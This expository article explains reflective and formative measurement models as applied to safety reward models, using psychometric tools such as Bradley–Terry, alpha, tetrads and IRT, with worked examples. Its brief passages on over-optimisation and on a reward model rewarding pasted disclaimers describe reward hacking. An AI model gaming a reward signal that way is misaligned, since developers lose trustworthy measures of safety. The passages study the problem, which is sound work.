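# Reflective and formative measurement models for safety in reward modeling

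## What a safety reward model is asked to measure

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which developers use to train a language model. In a safety reward model, the number should express how safe the response is. People compare or rate responses, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. This makes it a kind of measuring instrument. Psychometrics, which studies how to measure attributes that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence or depression, distinguishes two kinds of measurement model. In a reflective model, the attribute causes the observations used to measure it, while in a formative model, the observations cause or define the attribute. Which kind fits the safety of an AI response affects what developers should ask annotators and what counts as a good reward model.

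Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lithium. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels in the blood, that paracetamol is usually the better choice, and that a pharmacist can confirm this. It adds that Helen Marsh, who teaches at the local primary school, takes lithium for bipolar disorder and uses paracetamol. The medical advice is sound, but the response also discloses a named person's diagnosis, and someone has to reach one verdict on the whole response.

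### From judgements to a reward

The standard way to train a language model on such verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses for a pretrained language model to imitate. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs. The language model then answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version limited over-optimisation, in which a language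 model learns to score well on the reward model without giving answers that people consider better.

The usual link between pairs and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Let b be the lithium response as it stands and a the same response without the sentence about Helen Marsh, and suppose the reward model assigns 2.0 to a and 0.5 to b. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.818, the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer the version without the disclosure about 82 times in 100. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If an annotator picks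 a, the loss is about 0.20 and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If an annotator picks b, the loss is about 1.70 and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.818. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. Comparison data therefore contain no threshold at which a response becomes safe, and a comparison yields a winner whether both responses are dreadful or both are harmless. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that its contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. For the same reason, *From Approximation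 to Emergence* advises developers to judge a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and not to treat the raw score as a measure of absolute value.

Ratings can supply the missing point, provided annotators use the scale in the same way. In *BSO* (2026), a method for safety training, each response has its own safety label s, which is 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The reward is r − C·s, where r is a helpfulness score and C is a fixed penalty. If the lithium response has a helpfulness score of 1.8 and C is 5, its reward is 1.8 if it is labeled safe and −3.2 if it is labeled unsafe. That label comes either from one annotator or from some rule for combining several annotators' labels.

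Developers can also collect comparisons about harm alone. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke a language model into harmful behaviour and pick the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide, case by case, what "harmless" meant. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting the helpfulness choices. So the harm comparisons captured something other than general quality.

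Frontier AI developers still use human judgement of this kind. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the tasks it gives crowd workers. OpenAI attributes some of GPT‑6 Astra's improved alignment to its grading during reinforcement learning.

All these designs produce one number per response. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that RLHF therefore makes a strong assumption, that a single reward determines what people prefer. Even if that assumption holds, it doesn't establish what the number represents. The number could measure one underlying property, like a thermometer reading, or add up separate items, like the total on a bill.

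### Constructs, indicators and the direction of cause

A construct is the attribute that a score should capture, such as the safety of a response. An indicator is an observed variable that researchers use to measure a construct, such as an annotator's rating or a yes/no answer about one harm. A measurement model states how the two relate. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, stresses that a measurement model is a hypothesis about the world. For example, the claim that trust causes people's answers to three particular questions may be false, and defining "trust" does not make it true.

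Temperature is a standard example of a construct that causes its indicators. Warming a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it, but warming one thermometer in your hand doesn't warm the room. The thermometers are also interchangeable. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) point out in *Avoiding measurement dogma* that someone who knows the long-run average reading of one good thermometer has no need to look at another. Stenner, Stone and Burdick (2009) note in *Indexing vs. Measuring* that one can replace the mercury with another fluid, if its expansion properties are known, and still measure the same thing.

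Socioeconomic status, by contrast, is a construct that researchers define by its components (occupation, education and income), an example given by Edwards and Bagozzi (2000) in *On the nature and direction of relationships between constructs and measures*. A pay rise raises a person's status without changing their education. Antonoplis (2022) writes in *Studying Socioeconomic Status* that a change in overall status "need not change all indicators", although any change in an indicator changes status. The components tend to go together, but as Rigdon and colleagues observe, this is not because a separate thing called status causes them all.

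The components of status are also not interchangeable, whereas two working thermometers will agree about which of two rooms is warmer. Antonoplis reports that in 2016, Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, while those with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. A researcher who measures status by income will therefore report the opposite relationship between status and voting from one who measures it by education.

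### Three measurements under one name

Kruasom also argues that one label can call for different measurement models when the definition, the purpose or the level of analysis changes. "Safety" is such a label. People use it for at least three measurements, which differ in what they measure and what they use as indicators.

| Situation | Construct | Indicators | In the lithium case |
|---|---|---|---|
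| Several annotators judge one response | Safety of that response | Each annotator's rating | Five ratings on a scale from 1 (unsafe) to 7 (safe): 2, 2, 3, 2, 6 |
| Several harm categories describe one response | Overall safety of that response | A yes/no answer for each category | Privacy violation: yes. Harmful advice: no. Violent content: no |
| Many test prompts probe one language model | The language model's tendency to respond safely | The verdict on each of its responses | One failure among, say, 1,000 verdicts |

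With several annotators, it is natural to treat ratings like thermometer readings, because all five people read the same text and that text is a common cause of their ratings. If the annotator who gave a 6 skimmed past the name, the 6 is an error, and adding annotators will dilute it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find a similar chain of assumptions built into RLHF: each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal.

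Experiments by Ghafouri and colleagues cast some doubt on the idea that annotators' errors are random. They removed the most inconsistent annotators from two existing datasets of human feedback. The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random error could flip close verdicts, but over many ratings it should leave the average roughly unchanged. They found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions.

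Annotators can also disagree for reasons other than error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgements made in a cultural context and under time pressure, so two reasonable people may give different ones. OpenAI's contractors, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The annotator who gave a 6 may have noticed the name but think that a kindly mention of someone's medication does no harm. That annotator is mistaken if the developer wants to know whether the response breaks a privacy rule. But if the developer wants to know how acceptable the public finds the response, the 6 is part of the answer, as a vote is part of an election result, and discarding it changes the result. So whether the five ratings are readings of one fact or components of a total depends on what the developer wants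 to know.

With harm categories, even a single careful annotator produces several indicators. OpenAI first asked its contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful". According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI replaced this question with narrower ones because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The resulting form had a 1 to 7 rating of overall quality and yes/no questions about topics such as sexual content, violent content, denigration of a protected class and harmful advice.

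The lithium response would pass all four of those. The form had no question about privacy, and perhaps only a vaguer item about whether the response was inappropriate for a customer assistant would have caught the disclosure. If one underlying unsafety affects the answers to all the questions, omitting privacy makes the measurement somewhat less precise, but the remaining questions should still detect most of the problem. If the unsafety of a response consists of the particular harms in it, omitting privacy narrows what the form measures, and adding questions about violence won't fix that.

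The example gives some support to the composite view, because deleting one sentence changes the privacy answer from yes to no without changing any other answer. But an annotator who is appalled by the disclosure may also mark down the good advice about ibuprofen, and the answers would then be correlated because of the annotator's general impression.

When many prompts probe one language model, each response serves as an indicator rather than as the thing being measured. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in this setting as the subjects of measurement, the role people have in psychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly treats a language model's capability as a construct, and holds that different measurements of it should share a signal beyond the quirks of each question. It is at least plausible to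 look for a safety trait too, because a round of safety training can change how a language model handles thousands of prompts at once, including prompts that nobody used in the training. This is roughly what we would expect if one underlying trait influenced all the responses.

Yet developers often report an average score, which depends on the mix of questions in the test. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A simple average favours language models that are good at law, although there is no prior reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry. In the same way, a chatbot that gives sound medical advice but leaks diagnoses will score worse on a safety test with mostly privacy prompts than on one with mostly medical prompts, even though it behaves the same way in both.

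Evidence about one of these measurements does not carry over to another. If fifty language models vary widely in how much safety training they received, the well-trained ones will probably do better on both privacy and medical prompts. The two scores will then correlate across the fifty models, and a single trait may fit the data well. But among the responses of any one model, disclosing a diagnosis and recommending a dangerous dose could still be unrelated. Sühr and colleagues raise a similar worry about intelligence, that correlated benchmarks may measure little more than how much computation went into pretraining. A reward model scores responses one at a time, so a correlation across language models is weak evidence about what those scores mean.

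## Reflective models, in which a trait causes its indicators

A thermometer reading depends on the temperature of the room and on the thermometer. A reflective model makes the same claim about every indicator, and gives each one an equation:

x_i = ν_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here x_i is an indicator, such as annotator i's rating of a response, and ξ is the trait, such as the response's safety. The loading λ_i is how much the rating changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept ν_i is the expected rating when the trait is 0, so it includes an annotator's general leniency or strictness. The error ε_i covers everything else that affected the rating, such as overlooking a name. Errors average zero, and the standard model assumes they are unrelated to the trait and to one another.

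The idea goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman treated intelligence as the cause of people's scores on several tests. Nobody can check the equation for a single test, because ξ is unobserved. But the model also has testable implications for how several indicators behave together, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden point out in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003).

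### Correlations and local independence

Suppose Amy, Ben and Cara each rate the same large set of responses for safety, and the trait and all the ratings are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The intercepts are then zero, and each loading equals the correlation between that person's ratings and the trait. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for Amy, 0.7 for Ben and 0.6 for Cara. The squared loading is the share of the variance in a person's ratings that comes from the trait, which is 64% for Amy, 49% for Ben and 36% for Cara.

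The correlation between Amy's rating, 0.8ξ + ε_A, and Ben's, 0.7ξ + ε_B, is the average of their product over all the responses. Every term in the product that contains an error averages to zero, which leaves 0.8 × 0.7 times the average of ξ². That average is 1, so the correlation is 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.48 for Amy and Cara and 0.42 for Ben and Cara. In general, the correlation between indicators i and j is λ_iλ_j.

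A researcher who has only the three correlations can also calculate all three loadings, without observing the trait. For example, the square of Amy's loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so her loading is 0.8.

Among responses that are equally safe, ratings vary only because of errors. Since the errors are unrelated, Amy's rating of one of these responses doesn't help predict Ben's. Psychometricians call this local independence. It fails if Amy and Ben both tend to overlook names, because they will then agree that the lithium response is fine for a reason other than its safety.

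### Adding and dropping indicators

The three ratings sum to 2.1ξ plus three errors. The trait contributes 2.1² = 4.41 to the variance of this sum, and the errors contribute 0.36 + 0.51 + 0.64 = 1.51. The trait therefore accounts for 74.5% of the variance in the sum, compared with 64% for Amy's ratings alone. The percentage is higher for the sum because the trait's three contributions have the same sign, while the errors partly cancel.

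Researchers usually estimate this share with Cronbach's alpha. For k indicators,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the indicators' variances / variance of their total).

In the example, alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/5.92), or about 0.74. This is slightly below the true share of 74.5% because the two match only when the loadings are equal. With the same average correlation, alpha would be about 0.85 for six annotators and about 0.90 for ten.

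If Cara leaves, the correlation between Amy and Ben is still 0.56 and their loadings are unchanged. Alpha falls only to 0.72, compared with 0.59 if Amy leaves instead. Either way, the remaining ratings measure the same trait less precisely, which is why Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, describe indicators of similar quality as interchangeable. With only two annotators, though, there is just one correlation, which isn't enough to work out two loadings.

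Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one annotator to the next. Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Software Metrology*, give the example of a heart-rate monitor that always reads 10 beats per minute too low, which taking more readings will not fix. Similarly, if every annotator overlooks names, hiring more annotators makes the average more stable but does not correct it. Shared mistakes also raise the correlations between annotators, and therefore alpha.

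Alpha can be high even when the indicators measure more than one trait. For example, suppose each response is scored on two questions about privacy and two about violence. If the questions within each pair correlate at 0.9 but questions from different pairs correlate at only 0.2, alpha is about 0.75, a little higher than for Amy, Ben and Cara. Alpha is also a poor measure of quality for formative indicators, which need not correlate at all, as *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) notes.

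That work also points out that anyone who computes a score for an individual case has to combine the indicators, and so treats them as formative. Even if safety causes all three ratings, the researcher constructs the total from them. The total is an estimate of ξ, and 25.5% of its variance is error.

### Testing for a single trait with tetrads

With three indicators, the model has three loadings to fit three correlations, so a perfect fit is weak evidence for it. A fourth indicator raises the count to six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit. For example, if Dan's ratings are added with a loading of 0.5, they should correlate at 0.40 with Amy's, 0.35 with Ben's and 0.30 with Cara's.

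Four people can form two pairs in three ways. For each way, multiply the correlations within the pairs:

- Amy–Ben and Cara–Dan: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- Amy–Cara and Ben–Dan: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- Amy–Dan and Ben–Cara: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each multiplies the same four loadings. A tetrad is the difference between two such products, and the model implies that every tetrad is zero, or "vanishes". With the four questions about privacy and violence, by contrast, one tetrad is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.77, which reveals the two separate traits that alpha did not reveal.

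Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, used this to tell reflective from causal indicators. Indicators that cause a construct can correlate in any pattern, so their tetrads need not vanish. Sample tetrads are never exactly zero, so the test assesses whether they are further from zero than chance would explain. In earlier simulations, Bollen and Ting (1998), in *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads*, found that the usual test statistic becomes less accurate as samples get smaller and tetrads more numerous. Safety annotations are often yes/no answers or points on a short scale, and Hipp and Bollen (2003), in *Model Fit in Structural Equation Models with Censored, Ordinal, and Dichotomous Variables*, proposed a version of the test for such data.

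*Practical Application of the Vanishing Tetrad Test for Causal Indicator Measurement Models* (2009) calls the test perhaps the best empirical way to decide the direction of cause, while Bollen and Bauldry hold that no statistical test settles the matter. These views are compatible, since even the best test can be inconclusive. Suppose Cara and Dan trained together and picked up the same bad habits, so that their ratings correlate at 0.45 instead of 0.30. One tetrad is now 0.56 × 0.45 − 0.168 = 0.084, although safety still causes all four ratings. A non-zero tetrad is evidence against a model with one trait and independent errors, but it doesn't show which of those two assumptions is false. Vanishing tetrads are not conclusive either, since four unrelated indicators would also produce them.

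### Yes/no indicators

The straight-line equation suits ratings on a long scale. For pass/fail data it would predict some probabilities below 0 or above 1. Item response theory (IRT) replaces the line with the sigmoid curve that also appears in the Bradley–Terry model. In the two-parameter version, the probability of passing an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

By convention θ (theta) is the trait. If the items are test prompts and the subjects are language models, θ is a language model's tendency to respond safely. The difficulty b is the level of the trait at which a language model has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises around that level, which makes it the counterpart of a loading. Here are two invented prompts:

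| Trait θ | Easy prompt (a = 1, b = −1) | Hard prompt (a = 2, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% |

The hard prompt separates language models at 0 from those at 2 very well, but nearly every language model at −1 or below fails it, so it can't rank the weakest ones. A good test therefore needs prompts of varied difficulty. Local independence still applies, so a language model at θ = 1 passes both prompts with probability 0.88 × 0.50, or 44%. Researchers have fitted models of this family to safety benchmarks, and some models of annotator error have the same structure.

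If every item has a discrimination of 1, the formula reduces to σ(θ − b), known as the Rasch model. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a prompt in place of the rival response, so its zero point is also set by convention.

Borsboom and colleagues explain that a 70% probability of a correct answer in such a model can mean two things. Each person at a given level of intelligence may have a 70% chance of answering correctly, or 70% of the people at that level may always answer correctly and the rest never. We can't find out which is true of people, because we would have to wipe their memories between attempts. It is easy to find out for language models because, as Sühr and colleagues observe, every evaluation can start fresh. The difference matters for safety, since a prompt that succeeds against every language model 30% of the time is a different problem from one that always succeeds against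 the same 30% of models.

A reflective model can fit the data well even if the trait does not exist. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated the outcomes as answers to test items. The results agreed perfectly with the Rasch model, even though there is no coin-tossing ability for the test to measure. The model fits because it can give everyone the same θ and every coin the same difficulty, and because the tosses are independent.

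### Validity as a causal claim

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. A correlation between the score and the attribute is not enough. Careful responses often contain disclaimers, so the scores of a reward model that counted disclaimers might correlate quite well with safety. But if pasting a disclaimer onto a dangerous answer raises its score, the reward model is responding to disclaimers rather than to safety.

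*The Concept of Validity* concludes from this definition that validation should examine the process that leads from the attribute to the score, rather than the attribute's relations to other attributes. For the lithium response, that would mean checking whether annotators read the last sentence, realise that it discloses a diagnosis and lower their rating for that reason.

Borsboom and colleagues had argued a year earlier that the reflective model already requires the attribute to exist. In this model, ratings contain error, and a rating can only be in error if there is a true value that it differs from. Anyone who says the annotator was mistaken to give the lithium response a 6 is in effect assuming that there is a fact about how safe the response is. Someone who thinks there is no such fact can still average the ratings, but can't call the average an estimate of the response's safety.

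Showing that a trait exists can take a long time. Sühr and colleagues, who adopt the 2004 definition, give the example of working memory. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that it was distinct from short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments to show that the two are connected but separate.

### Intervening on the trait or on an indicator

Bollen and Bauldry recommend checking the causal claim with a thought experiment about changing the construct or an indicator. If changing the construct should change all the indicators, they are reflective, and if changing an indicator should change the construct, that indicator is causal. Their example is perceived health, with five questions from a 1991 US survey. Someone who comes to feel healthier will probably rate their health higher and report more satisfaction with it. Feeling healthier doesn't change whether they were in hospital last year,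 but a hospital stay may well make them feel less healthy. Bollen and Bauldry therefore treat the two ratings as reflective and the three questions about doctor's visits, hospitalisation and disability as causal, which shows that one questionnaire can contain both kinds of indicator.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) make the prediction quantitative in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*. If an intervention affects the indicators only through the trait, it must shift each one in proportion to its loading. Suppose that deleting private disclosures from a set of responses raises their safety by half a standard deviation. Amy's ratings should then rise by 0.40 on average, Ben's by 0.35 and Cara's by 0.30, which is 0.5 times each rater's loading. If Amy's ratings rise by 0.40 and Ben's don't move, the deletions did not work through a single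 trait that drives both. Changing one indicator directly, without changing the trait, should leave the others unchanged.

The same proportions must hold for anything else related to the trait, including its later effects. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used this to test the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire with five items, a high alpha and apparently one dominant factor. An earlier analysis of a large US survey had found that higher scores on four of the items were associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of dying over the next four years. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was about 2%. Using data from 12,135 people in the survey, they found this pattern incompatible with a single trait causing all five answers (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). A second test, which did not rely on estimated loadings, gave the same result.

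VanderWeele and Vansteelandt distinguish a "basic" factor model, which only describes how the indicators vary together, from a "structural" one, in which all outside causes and effects also pass through the trait. The life satisfaction items could fit the basic model well and still fail the structural one. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) makes the same distinction for formative models. Most of the usual evidence for a scale, including alpha, is relevant only to the basic model. A scale that fails the structural model can still be useful, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt consider this one a reasonable summary of several aspects of satisfaction. However, the total of such a scale can hide differences between items that matter for the outcome.

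### When the same score means different things in different groups

Comparing groups requires a further assumption, measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues, who set out both the reflective and the formative equations for machine learning researchers, use a 1993 definition by the psychometrician William Meredith:

F(x | ξ = y, g) = F(x | ξ = y).

F is the distribution of the indicators and g is a group. The equation means that at any given level of the trait, the indicators have the same distribution in every group. If Amy rates Spanish responses more harshly than equally safe English ones, invariance fails, and the lower average for Spanish responses may be due to her harshness. One weaker form, metric invariance, requires equal loadings but allows different intercepts, so a one-unit change in the trait has the same effect on the indicators in both groups, but the groups' averages are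 not comparable.

Psychometricians call it differential item functioning (DIF) when an item behaves differently across groups with the same level of the construct. Suppose a test prompt uses English slang, and its difficulty is 0 for language models trained mostly on English and 1 for those trained mostly on Chinese. With a discrimination of 1, a language model at θ = 0.5 passes 62% of the time if it is in the English group and 38% if it is in the Chinese group.

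A gap in pass rates may mean that one group is less safe, so to establish DIF, researchers have to compare language models with the same level of the trait. They estimate that level from the other prompts. This works if only a few prompts are affected. If every prompt were harder for the Chinese group by the same amount, the data would look the same as if that group were less safe.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate a failure of invariance with a personality questionnaire. One item, which asks whether a person "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 among 470 people, but 0.25 when the researchers gave the questionnaire 100 times to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Open-mindedness therefore explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers to the item but only 6% in GPT-4's. The researchers conclude that the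 item can't be used to measure a language model's personality. They also had to leave 18 of the 60 items out of the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

The conclusion seems right, but the human loading reflects differences between people, while the GPT-4 loading reflects variation in one language model's answers between runs. Borsboom and colleagues show that a model of differences between people implies nothing about variation within one person, so the item might have loaded quite differently across 470 separate language models. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that treating a language model as a population is disputable.

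## Formative models, in which indicators make up the construct

A formative model turns the reflective equation around, so that the construct depends on the indicators:

η = τ + Σ γ_i y_i + δ

Here η is the construct and y_i is an indicator, such as an annotator's yes/no answer about one harm category. The weight γ_i is how much the construct changes when that indicator rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The constant τ sets the zero point, and the leftover term δ covers anything else that determines the construct. The whole construct has one δ, whereas in the reflective model each indicator has its own error.

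Bollen and Bauldry credit the sociologist H. M. Blalock with first distinguishing, in 1964, indicators that cause a construct from indicators that the construct causes. One of their examples is exposure to stress, which people accumulate by changing jobs, divorcing or moving house. It would be odd to say that exposure to stress made them move.

### Three unrelated harms

Suppose a developer's policy lists only three harms: privacy violations, harmful advice and violent content. Each occurs in 10% of responses, independently of the others. The developer gives each a weight of 1 and sets τ and δ to zero, so η is the number of these harms in a response, and a higher η means a less safe response.

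Each yes/no answer has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Since the harms are independent, the variance of the total is 0.27, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 0.27/0.27) = 0. A researcher who judged the form by its alpha would reject it, even though it covers every harm in the policy and careful annotators would all fill it in the same way. Amy, Ben and Cara's ratings had an alpha of 0.74 because the safety of the responses influenced them all. Formative indicators need no common cause, so they can correlate positively, negatively or not at all. Kruasom lists the evidence that matters for them, including whether they cover the construct's content, how much they overlap and how much the result changes when a researcher leaves one out.

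However, a low alpha doesn't show that indicators are formative. In *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, Edwards (2011) criticizes researchers who draw this conclusion when they may just have badly designed reflective measures. Three annotators who answered at random would also produce an alpha of about 0.

Among 1,000 responses, about 271 will contain at least one of the three harms. If the developer deletes the privacy question, the form will miss the 81 whose only harm is a privacy violation, including the lithium response. When Cara left, the remaining ratings still measured the same trait, a little less precisely, but deleting the privacy question changes the construct itself, because η becomes the number of harms other than privacy violations.

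Overlap between indicators causes problems in a formative model, although it is useful in a reflective one, where it allows errors to cancel. Suppose a form asks both about hateful content and about denigration of a protected class, and the two answers correlate at 0.95. If both have a weight of 1, one slur counts twice. If a researcher estimates the weights by regression, the standard error of each is 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2, times what it would be with uncorrelated answers. The data may determine the combined weight of the two questions quite well but provide almost no information about how to divide it, so one sample might give 0.8 and 0.2, and the next 0.1 and 0.9.

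### Causal indicators, composite indicators and covariates

Researchers use the word "formative" for two different models. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, an article on health questionnaires, describes a formative construct as one that its indicators determine completely. Kruasom keeps δ in the equation and considers it the difference between the model and a deterministic index. Bollen and Bauldry think this ambiguity causes much of the dispute over formative measurement, and they use a separate name for each model.

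A *causal indicator* fits the definition of the construct and affects it, but does not completely determine it. For example, a hospital stay lowers people's perceived health, but so do many things the survey does not cover, and these other causes make up δ. Since γ is the indicator's effect on the construct, it should stay roughly the same whichever consequence of perceived health a researcher studies.

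A *composite indicator* is one of the variables that someone combines into a score by a rule. The indicators fully determine the score, so δ is zero. Whoever computes the score chooses the weights, so they do not represent effects. The indicators need not be conceptually related. Bollen and Bauldry describe a researcher who combines age, sex and race into one demographic score only to compare their joint influence with that of education. The count of harms above is a composite, as is the total on a bill.

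A *covariate* is a variable that is included because omitting it would bias the other estimates, even though it doesn't measure the construct. For example, age affects perceived health but isn't part of what "perceived health" means. In safety annotation, the language of a prompt might be a covariate. It could be related both to which harms occur and to how unsafe people find the response, but it isn't part of the definition of safety.

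A large δ means that the indicators leave out much of what determines the construct, though it is easy to mistake δ for measurement error. Suppose people's overall sense of how unsafe a response is depends partly on its tone, and the annotation form has no question about tone. The effect of tone then becomes part of δ, even if every annotator answered every question correctly.

The weights of causal indicators can also differ between groups, which Bollen and Bauldry compare to differential item functioning. For example, disclosing a diagnosis might lower perceived safety a great deal in one country but very little in another.

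### Why the weights need an outcome

We could work out the loadings for Amy, Ben and Cara from their correlations because the reflective model explains those correlations by a shared cause. A formative model takes the correlations between its indicators as given. The three harms have zero correlation whether their weights are 1, 1 and 1 or 10, 5 and 0, so data about the harms can't determine the weights, however much we collect. *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver* (Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom, 2015) observes that even data on an entire population would leave infinitely many ways to combine the indicators.

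One solution is to choose the weights, which makes the score a composite. The other is to add something that the construct affects and estimate the weights from that. Let z₁ be an outcome, such as a reader's overall rating of how unsafe a response is, and suppose z₁ = η + e₁, where e₁ is error. Substituting the formative equation for η gives

z₁ = τ + Σ γ_i y_i + (δ + e₁).

This is an ordinary regression, so the researcher can estimate the weights, but can see only the sum of δ and e₁. If the harms explain half the variance in the ratings, the other half could come from other causes of perceived unsafety or from careless rating, and the researcher can't tell which from the data.

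A second outcome separates the two. Suppose another reader's rating is z₂ = λη + e₂ plus a constant. Every harm then affects z₂ λ times as much as it affects z₁, so comparing the two regressions gives λ. If the readers' errors are unrelated, then after the researcher subtracts what the harms explain, the two ratings share only δ, and what remains of them has a covariance of λ × Var(δ). If λ is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.2, the variance of δ is 0.4.

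Bollen and Bauldry fitted a model of this form to the answers of 483 people in the survey of perceived health, with the two ratings as outcomes. The model fitted well (χ² = 1.66 with 2 degrees of freedom), while a model that treated all five questions as reflective fitted badly (χ² = 61.39 with 5). One reason is that hospitalisation or disability in the past year correlated at −0.23 with hospitalisation or disability in the four years before, when two signs of poor health ought to correlate positively. The variance of δ was clearly above zero, which rules out a pure composite. People who gave the same answers about their medical history still differed in how healthy they felt, and this showed up in both ratings.

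### Interpretational confounding

If the weights depend on an outcome, the meaning of the construct may too. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) made this their main objection to formative models in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*. They call it interpretational confounding, which means that the estimated construct is not the one the researcher had in mind. They advise researchers to use reflective measures whenever possible.

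A small example shows how it works. Two researchers have the same data on the three unrelated harms, and both want to estimate a construct they call "overall harm". One uses legal complaints as the outcome, and the other uses the distress that readers report. Their regressions give these weights:

| Harm | Weight from legal complaints | Weight from readers' distress |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.6 | 0.1 |
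| Harmful advice | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Violent content | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The first researcher gives the lithium response 0.6, and the second gives it 0.1. For a response whose only fault is gratuitous violence, the first gives 0.1 and the second 0.6, so they disagree about which response is worse. Across all responses, the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.46, even though they have the same name and use the same indicators.

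Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that this can't happen if the model is true. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, give the algebra. If all effects pass through the construct, indicator i affects outcome j by γ_i β_j, where β_j is the construct's effect on that outcome. The ratio of an indicator's effects on outcomes j and k is then β_j/β_k, the same for every indicator. In the table the ratio is 6 for privacy, 1 for advice and 1/6 for violence. No single construct could produce this pattern, so a researcher with enough data who put both outcomes into one model would find that it fitted badly.

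Bollen argues that weights shift because the model is wrong and has too few outcomes to expose the error. He argues that reflective indicators have the same problem when their model is wrong. Bainter and Bollen (2014) tested this explanation by simulation in *Interpretational Confounding or Confounded Interpretations of Causal Indicators?* and found that the weights were stable across correctly specified models. Bollen and Bauldry suggest that the two sides were partly talking about different things, since the weights of a composite can be expected to change when a researcher tunes them to a new outcome, but the effects of causal indicators should not.

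Real data are less comforting, because nobody knows in advance which model is correct. Franke and colleagues used figures on 331 films to estimate "personnel attractiveness" from the pulling power of each film's stars, director and producer. They tried several pairs of outcomes:

| Outcomes | Stars | Director | Producer | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cinema screens, weeks 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 6% |
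| Critics' and viewers' ratings | −0.05 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 2% |
| Short-term and long-term box office | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 8% |

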